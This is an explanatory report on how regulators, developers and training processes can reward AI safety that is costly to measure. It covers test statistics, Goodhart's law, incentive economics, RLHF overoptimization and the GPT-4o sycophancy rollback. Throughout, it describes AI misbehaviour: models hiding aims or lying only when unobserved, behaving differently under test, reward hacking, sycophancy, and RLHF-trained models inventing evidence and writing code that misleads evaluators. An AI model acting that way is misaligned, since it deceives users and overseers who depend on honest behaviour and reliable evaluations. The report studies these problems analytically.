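# Rewarding AI developers and AI systems for safety that is costly to measure

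## Why safety is costly to measure and what gets rewarded instead

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, and much of it concerns properties that are expensive to measure. To test whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes working code, engineers can give it a few hundred programming problems, run its programs and count how many work, all within a day. No comparable test shows that the model will never deceive its user. Even after a thousand honest answers, it may still lie in situations the engineers did not try or in ways they cannot recognise.

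Regulators, customers, insurers and the developers themselves still want to reward safety, but they have to base the reward on something they can observe. Economists call whoever sets a reward the principal, and whoever the reward is meant to influence the agent. Here the agent may be a company, an auditor or an AI system in training. (Engineers also use "agent" for an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, which this report calls an "AI agent".) The principal wants a safety property, meaning a feature of the AI system that affects how much harm it may cause, such as honesty or a low rate of dangerous failures. The true value of that property is the ground truth, which the principal learns at great expense, late, or never. So the principal rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property.

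A proxy for safety can change without safety itself changing. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, and warned that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

### Five sources of the cost

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's database once in a million sessions, a test of five thousand sessions has about a 1 in 200 chance of catching it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, so a failure that no tester saw can still occur daily after release.

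A harm may also appear years later. No one can measure until the 2040s whether children who learn to write with an AI tutor reason worse at twenty-five, but the company has to choose this year's model using this year's satisfaction ratings. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) observes more generally that when an outcome falls outside the period data can cover, people measure intermediate outcomes instead, and they may not know how those relate to the final goal.

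Other properties are internal to the system and cannot be observed directly. An honest model and a model with a concealed aim can give identical answers to every question on a test. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a developer who changes how a deceptive model is trained and then finds fewer deceptions. The number of detected deceptions would fall whether the model had become honest, become a better liar, or learned to judge when it would get caught and lie only when it would not.

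Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as harm. A model's explanation of how nerve agents act on the body helps a medical student and might help a poisoner, so reasonable people will score it differently. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those 36 offered a principled justification for the distinction.

Lastly, a system may behave differently when someone tests it. A model that runs a company's payments unsupervised has opportunities to misbehave that it never had in the laboratory. If it can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, its good conduct in the laboratory is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Karnofsky compares the tester to King Lear, who judged his daughters by what they told him while he still held the crown. Unlike a hidden aim that never affects the answers,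 this misbehaviour would be plain to anyone watching, but it happens after testing has ended.

A larger testing budget helps a lot with the first of these difficulties but little with the rest. Measuring harms that appear late requires waiting, and detecting hidden aims requires a way to examine the model's internal computations. When people disagree about what counts as harm, someone has to decide, because more data can't settle the question.

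### The arithmetic of rare failures

Rarity is the source of cost that statisticians can price. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline value solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

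Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations to use it.

For AI systems the rule sets a steep price:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
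|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

These figures hold only if no trial fails. A single failure in the 30,000 trials raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how many people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 failures daily, and a rate of 1 in a million still means 1,000. The true rate may be far below the bound, but a clean record of that length cannot rule out the higher rate.

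Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade ago. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on research at the RAND Corporation, reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers. The figure again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by the death rate per mile. *Driving to Safety*, the paper on that research by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety.

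A clean test has some value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's research arm, argues that its value depends on how common the harm is. A model that does harm once in 100 prompts, on average, has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without doing any. But a perfect score on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, does little to distinguish a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does harm half as often. The first has a 59% chance of a perfect score, and the second has a 77% chance.

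Jones and colleagues partly avoid the need for millions of trials. For each test query, they record the probability of the bad output, even when the model did not produce it. This identifies, for example, a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliciting instructions for making chlorine gas, which a pass-or-fail test would probably record as a pass. They then fit a line through the tail of the distribution, using the ten most dangerous queries in the test set, and extrapolate to a larger number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a catastrophe, and the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

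### When the trials do not resemble real use

The rule of three makes the same assumption. It bounds the failure rate for the kind of trial the tester ran, and that bound applies to real use only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose 1 in 100 real requests comes in a long session where the model can read the user's passwords, the model misuses them in 1 in 100 of those sessions, and the test includes no such sessions. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, but after a million clean trials the tester would conclude that it was below 3 in a million. Ten million more trials of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in that wrong conclusion. The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of a dozen questions provide far less evidence than thirty thousand separate questions.

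Statisticians have solved part of this problem. Developers can often fix the failures they have seen, so the kinds they haven't seen are the greater concern. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it looks good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary 95% guarantee. The method can also correct for differences between test tasks and real ones, but only if the tester knows what those differences are, and testers of a new product often don't.

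Tasks with many steps add a further difficulty, because the same clean record can support very different claims. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The tester starts the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails all forty times. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts before the tester can no longer promise, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 in 100. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make only 10. Both figures hold only if the agent does no better at any milestone in real use than it did from the tester's prepared starting points, and the audit does not test whether that is true.

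### Goodhart's law

An incomplete proxy can get worse once a reward depends on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

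Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind this. The mildest is *regressional*. An imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the highest score usually reflects a large error as well as a large value of the goal. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score has chosen partly for luck. If true safety and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a version that scores ten points above average is on average only five points safer. The top-scoring version is still the best bet of the twenty, but its score probably overstates its safety.

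In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but diverges from it at the extremes. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more may well do less harm, but a chatbot trained to refuse almost everything will also turn away a parent who asks what to do about a swallowed battery. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

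The *causal* variant arises when the principal changes the proxy without changing the goal. For example, honest models may admit uncertainty more often than dishonest ones, but training a model to open every answer with "I may be wrong" does not make it honest. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim expects mistakes about cause and effect to appear mainly after full deployment, because the people who design limited tests already have the relevant causes in mind when they choose which actions to permit.

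In the *adversarial* variant, someone else exploits the proxy to reach their own goal. For example, a model with a concealed aim might behave well in every test so that its developer will release it. Manheim and Garrabrant also place the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An adversary can use any of the other mechanisms, so the variants often occur together.

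El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy further doesn't help achieve the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often the proxy is very wrong. A long tail favours the strong form. A safety score that is always slightly wrong may therefore be a better target than one that is nearly always exact but occasionally rates a disastrous model as excellent.

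### Who earns what

AI systems receive their rewards in training. After each attempt at a task, a program computes a score and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. Unlike a wage, which gives a worker a reason to act differently, a training score changes the model itself, including in ways that its developer did not intend. Engineers use the term "reward hacking" when a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

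For developers the rewards are commercial and legal. A good safety record attracts customers and staff. A certificate, which is a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, may let a developer enter a market or serve as a defence in court, and an insurer may charge a lower premium to a company that looks careful. Much of this already depends on test results. Kaur notes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. A developer that pursues good test results also has fewer people left for safety work that no test covers, which economists call the multitask problem.

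The company being audited often pays the auditor, and if it dislikes a finding, it can hire a different one next year. The public can rarely check whether an audit was any good, because that would require measuring the safety property again, which is so costly that people relied on an auditor to do it.

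## The economics of rewarding one task when another cannot be measured

A developer that diverts effort from untested safety work to improve its test results is behaving as a standard economic model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) devised the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why employers very often paid a fixed wage, even though the theory of the day implied that they should tie pay to results wherever they could measure results well.

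Their leading example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills covered by the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects how much people work and what they work on.

### Why a flat wage can be best

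Suppose an engineer on a flat wage willingly works 10 hours a day and doesn't mind how she divides them between capability (what the model can do) and safety. The employer can measure her capability work but not her safety work. If she spends m hours on capability and s hours on safety, the product is worth √(m × s), so it is worthless if she spends no time on either one of them. The employer asks for an even split, she agrees, and the product is worth √(5 × 5) = 5.

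Now the employer adds a bonus for capability. The engineer works 14 hours instead of 10, but every hour on safety would cost her an hour's bonus, so she spends all 14 on capability. The value falls to √(14 × 0) = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. They assume that the product is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, that the two tasks are equally tiring per hour, and that the agent will do some work without extra pay. Under those assumptions, any bonus for the measured task is worse than a fixed wage. This holds even if the agent doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on risk aversion, which was the usual explanation for weak incentives.

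A one-cent bonus does so much damage because the engineer is otherwise indifferent between the tasks. In a less extreme version of the model, she has her own reasons to do some safety work, and a bonus draws her away from it only gradually. If the employer can measure capability without error, the best bonus per hour is

B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on capability, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on safety, and d is the number of safety hours that each extra capability hour displaces. If B₁ is $100, B₂ is $120 and d is one half, the best bonus is $40. If an hour of safety work is worth $300, the best bonus is −$50, and the employer should discourage capability work even though it is useful.

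The displacement can also be negative, because one kind of work can make the other easier. For example, an engineer who builds good tools for tracing a program's errors will find both ordinary and dangerous bugs more easily. The best bonus is then more than $100. The size of the best bonus therefore depends largely on whether safety and capability work compete for the same effort or support each other, which may differ from one safety property to another.

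A flat wage also requires the principal to control the agent's other rewards. A regulator of AI companies lacks that control, because customers already pay developers for capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe how a principal can instead encourage an unmeasured task by reducing the rewards for activities that compete with it. They show that an employer should forbid more outside activities when performance is harder to measure, and they suggest that this partly explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies. A rule against releasing a model before a safety review similarly removes the profit from skipping the review, even though no one has measured how safe the model is.

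The evidence they cite from business fits the model. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant, so she has less reason to sacrifice it for short-term sales. These patterns have other possible explanations, but Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, reports that recent empirical work had also found that people shifted effort towards rewarded activities.

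### Splitting the job

An employer can also give the two tasks to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two identical workers with many small tasks, the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter workload.

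Giving the two tasks to different engineers lets the employer reward capability without drawing anyone away from safety. In the example above, one engineer could earn the bonus and spend 14 hours on capability, while a colleague on a flat wage spends 10 hours on safety. The value would be √(14 × 10), or about 11.8. Two engineers on flat wages who each divided their time evenly would produce √(10 × 10) = 10. This comparison doesn't subtract the bonus payment or account for the burden of the four extra hours of work.

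An AI company can split its staff in this way, provided the team on the bonus cannot overrule the safety team. Splitting a model is difficult because the same answer has to be both helpful and honest, and training on a helpfulness score changes the same network that determines whether the answer is honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge this limit in factory work, where a worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care. They also concede that their result on splitting jobs depends on strong simplifications, such as assuming that tasks are small enough for the employer to group in any way.

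### Precise measures of the wrong thing

A measure can be free of error and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) finds that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally fails to produce the best possible behaviour, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. How well such pay works depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

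Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, illustrates the point with Volkswagen, whose staff could meet ambitious sales targets by improving the cars or by cheating on emissions. An accurate count of cars sold can include sales won by cheating.

The same can happen with a safety benchmark. Suppose a developer can raise its score by fixing dangerous behaviour or by training the model on leaked test questions. Each point gained by fixing behaviour is worth $1 to the public. Each point gained from leaked questions costs the public 50 cents, because people trust the model more than they should. Gaining x points by either method costs the developer x²/2 dollars. A bonus of $1 a point leads it to gain one point by each method. The public gains 50 cents, the developer spends $1 on the work, and the two together are 50 cents worse off than with no bonus.

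The best bonus is 25 cents a point, which produces only an eighth of the net benefit the public could get by paying for real fixes alone. If gaming the test were half as expensive as fixing the model, the best bonus would be zero. Using a larger benchmark to make the score more precise wouldn't change these figures, because the score already has no error.

### The model applied to AI training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They describe the quality of a system's work as a list of dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity and honesty, and assume that the evaluation covers only some of them. The system has a fixed budget of effort. It divides the budget as if each dimension had an "effective weight":

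- for a measured dimension, λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unmeasured dimension, (1 − λ)w

Here w is the dimension's value to the developer and r is its weight in the training reward. The "alignment gap", λ, lies between 0 and 1 and describes how far the reward, rather than the developer's real goal, determines the system's behaviour. The preprint claims only that a model behaves as if it calculated these weights, not that it literally does.

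For example, a system might divide an effort budget of 100 between two dimensions that the developer values equally, with w = 1 for each. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort put into it, and total value is the sum of the two qualities, so the ideal split is 50/50. Only the first dimension is measured, and the alignment gap is 0.5. With a reward weight of 1, the effective weights are 1 for the measured dimension and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. Because of the square roots, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the system puts four times as much effort into the measured dimension as into the unmeasured one.

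| Reward weight | Effort on measured / unmeasured | Loss of value against 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 / 31 | 2% |
| 1 | 80 / 20 | 5% |
| 3 | 94 / 6 | 14% |

Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured dimension gets less effort than it should whenever the ideal and actual splits of effort both give every dimension some. The proof is sound, but the result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the reward adds weight to every measured dimension and none to the others. The assumptions do not determine the size of the distortion. With an alignment gap of 0.1 and a reward weight of 1, the loss is about 0.1%. But if the value were the product of the two qualities rather than their sum, so that a failure in one ruined the other, a 94/6 split would lose 53%.

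According to one of the preprint's corollaries, a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because the reward weight is half the true value and the dimension still gets 69% of the effort. The preprint gives an intuition but no proof for another corollary, that wider evaluation and a smaller alignment gap reinforce each other.

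The preprint also argues that reward hacking gets worse without limit as AI agents gain more tools. It is right that evaluations can cover a shrinking share of the dimensions of quality, but lower coverage doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer that maintains three checks per tool would then cover at most 55% of the dimensions in the first case and 6% in the second. Now suppose the evaluation measures just one of 100 equally valued dimensions, with a reward weight of 1 and an alignment gap of 0.5. The loss is about 0.5%, a tenth of the loss when it measures one of two, because the measured dimension draws only a little effort from each of the other 99.

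Wang and Huang label two other claims as conjectures. They suggest that, above some level of capability, a system would start putting effort into making its own work harder to evaluate. A more capable system might then be worth less to its developer. They offer a partial argument for this and leave experiments on the whole framework to future work. They propose, for example, giving the same model more and more tools to see whether it gets worse on the dimensions that no one evaluates.

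### When optimising a proxy does harm

In Wang and Huang's model, the system still gives some weight to what no one measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), consider a system that gives no weight to anything unmeasured. In their model, a person cares about many attributes of the world but includes only some of them in the system's objective. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means worsening another.

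In one example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they ask the system to maximise only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two attributes the system is asked to maximise.

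Their first theorem says that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could still sacrifice some of that attribute to improve the proxy. Their second theorem says that optimising any fixed and incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

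In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for the second. Neth imagines a world whose value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, where neither can fall below zero and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why the proxy does harm in only one. Compactness also excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, although a proxy can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

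Neth proposes two conditions instead. "Minimal Balance" holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never achieves the best outcome. "Actual Balance" holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. The world that starts at (3, 3) meets both conditions, and the one that starts at (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance.

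Actual Balance seems plausible for honesty, because a chatbot that is sometimes honest is probably better than a more popular one that is never honest. But the result describes the long run, when optimisation has gone as far as it can. It does not show when the harm begins, or whether a developer who stops training after a month will see any.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system could keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the proxy would be a real gain, or people could keep changing the proxy as the situation changes. Neth replies that both remedies require people to measure the omitted attributes, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. A more modest strategy is to stop when things get worse. People then need to judge only whether total value is rising or falling, but that can also be hard when harm appears late.

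Neth also shows the potential value of better measurement. The best possible state in the example has a total of about 6.64, and maximising happiness alone falls about 2.4 short of that. Learning and pursuing the true goal is therefore worthwhile if doing so lowers the total by less than 2.4.

### Random audits

Measuring the true goal in every case may cost too much, but a principal can measure it in a few cases chosen at random. If the agent doesn't know which cases those will be, it has a reason to behave well in all of them. For an agent that cares only about its average profit, cheating does not pay if

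audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping safety work, the regulator audits one developer in ten, and an audit detects skipped work half the time. A developer that skips the work has a 5% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million to deter it. Doubling either the number of audits or the detection rate would reduce the minimum penalty to $100 million.

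False accusations raise the required penalty because honest developers are sometimes punished too, which reduces the advantage of honesty. If 5% of audits of honest developers lead to a false accusation, the penalty must exceed about $222 million. An honest developer would then lose an average of $1.1 million to false accusations.

A large penalty can make up for infrequent audits only if the developer can pay it, and a company can lose no more than it owns. No penalty is large enough if audits can never detect the problem, as when no known method can identify a model's hidden aim. Random audits therefore work best for properties that are expensive to check but that an expert can reliably assess, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported. For these properties, the principal can also have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the first auditor's measurements, which is called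 a back-check.

### Contracts for unknown actions

So far the principal has known what the agent might do instead of the desired work, but a developer may not know this about a new AI system. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks what contract a principal should offer if she knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the highest payoff she can guarantee whatever the others are.

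His answer is to pay the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose the agent receives one third, and the principal knows of one action that would leave the agent with $400 on average after its costs. The agent may know of other actions, but it will choose one of them only if that leaves it with at least $400. Since the principal keeps two thirds of the output, twice the agent's share, she can expect at least $800 whatever the agent does.

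A bonus for reaching a target gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the known action produces $1,200 and the principal pays $400 for any output of at least $900. The agent may find a cheaper action that produces exactly $900, leaving the principal with $500. Carroll proves that no fixed contract offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) later showed that the principal can often do better by choosing at random between several linear contracts, if she believes that randomising protects her against the worst case.

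Carroll's result requires the principal to observe the output she cares about, which she often can't do for safety. It also assumes that the worst possible output is zero and that the agent's pay never falls below zero. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that this excludes actions an AI agent might be able to take, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal.

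Suppose the agent discovers an action that produces $3,000 half the time and causes a loss of $1 million the other half. Its one-third share gives it $1,000 when the action succeeds and nothing when it fails, an average of $500, so it chooses the new action over the known one, which gives it $400. The contract was supposed to guarantee the principal $800, but she now either gains $2,000 or loses $1 million, an average loss of $499,000.

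Making the agent share the loss would remove the temptation, but the agent would need to be able to pay a third of $1 million. The principal could instead measure output relative to the worst case, so that avoiding the loss counted as producing $1 million. At the same one-third share, she would then owe more than $333,000 to an agent that did nothing. AISI lists as an open problem how best to trade off an AI system's usefulness against a lower probability of harm.

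## Human approval as a stand-in for honesty and quality

Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval, because a person can say which of two answers she prefers much faster than an expert can establish which one is true. Engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A typical version has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train a text-predicting model to imitate them.
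2. The model writes two answers to a new request, and a person picks the better one. The developers collect thousands of these choices.
3. The developers train a reward model to predict the choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The chatbot answers more requests, and the developers train it on the reward model's scores, so no person needs to read the answers.

In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of people would choose A, and if it scores three points higher, about 95% would. An answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that it affected people's choices.

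*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. The developer wants correct answers, but training raises the reward model's score. Score and correctness can differ because the reward model can mispredict what people will approve of, and people can misjudge whether an answer is correct.

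### When the reward model mispredicts its judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of the reward model's errors. Measuring true approval throughout training would have taken too many human judgements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised chatbots against the smaller models, and checked how the gold score changed.

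They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so the chatbot itself doesn't change. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot, as in step 4 above. For both, the researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from those of the starting model, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the KL divergence. With d as its square root, the true reward followed these curves:

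- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n selection. True reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, returns to its starting level of zero at d = 10, and is negative beyond that, while the proxy score keeps rising. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think the answers at d = 10 were the best so far, when they were no better than the untrained model's.

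That example goes well beyond the data. Reaching d = 5 would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2, and a curve fitted to experiments with at most 1,000 answers correctly predicted those results. For reinforcement learning, the constants are on a different scale. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward would peak at a d of about 2.7 and return to zero at about 7.4.

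True reward fell less when reward models were larger or trained on more comparisons, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep favouring length even when answers are so long that extra length no longer helps.

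*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in this measure and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add what Gao and colleagues could not pin down, which is how the attainable gain depends on the amount of data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

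σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the KL divergence (d²), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the ceiling by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained at least 97% of the variation in true reward.

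Those experiments again used a reward model in place of a human, so they can't reveal the errors that people make. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

### When the judges are wrong as well

Wen and colleagues had people judge model output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. In one task, a chatbot read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to check. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

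RLHF barely improved correctness, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
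| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain the change. In the story task, the trained chatbot invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. In programming, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. The researchers had rewarded it during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students checked programs in much the same way.

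The story results have a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, found from the code that the reward model was never given the story. The chatbot was given only the opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. Training could hardly reward truth under those conditions, so the chatbot could improve only by sounding persuasive.

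The critics reran the setting that used the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer chatbot and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. One of the original researchers told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either.

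So the story results are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They show what training can produce when the reward cannot depend on the truth, which can happen wherever the truth is hard to check. A patient who rates a chatbot's diagnosis, for example, has little way to check it. The programming result has less serious flaws, but the training process cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code.

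### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company's users can push a model in the same direction as its paid judges do. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it uncritically praised virtually any idea and supported outright delusions. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

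The fullest account of the causes is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

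The multitask model from economics predicts this kind of result. Wang and Huang use sycophancy as an example. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but incorrect one, the reward gives too much weight to satisfaction relative to accuracy.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial could not serve as an independent check because it measured approval, which the update had been partly trained on. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

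Users also rate an answer before any delayed harm can appear. In *30th April 2025*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback.

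### Reward hacking that spreads

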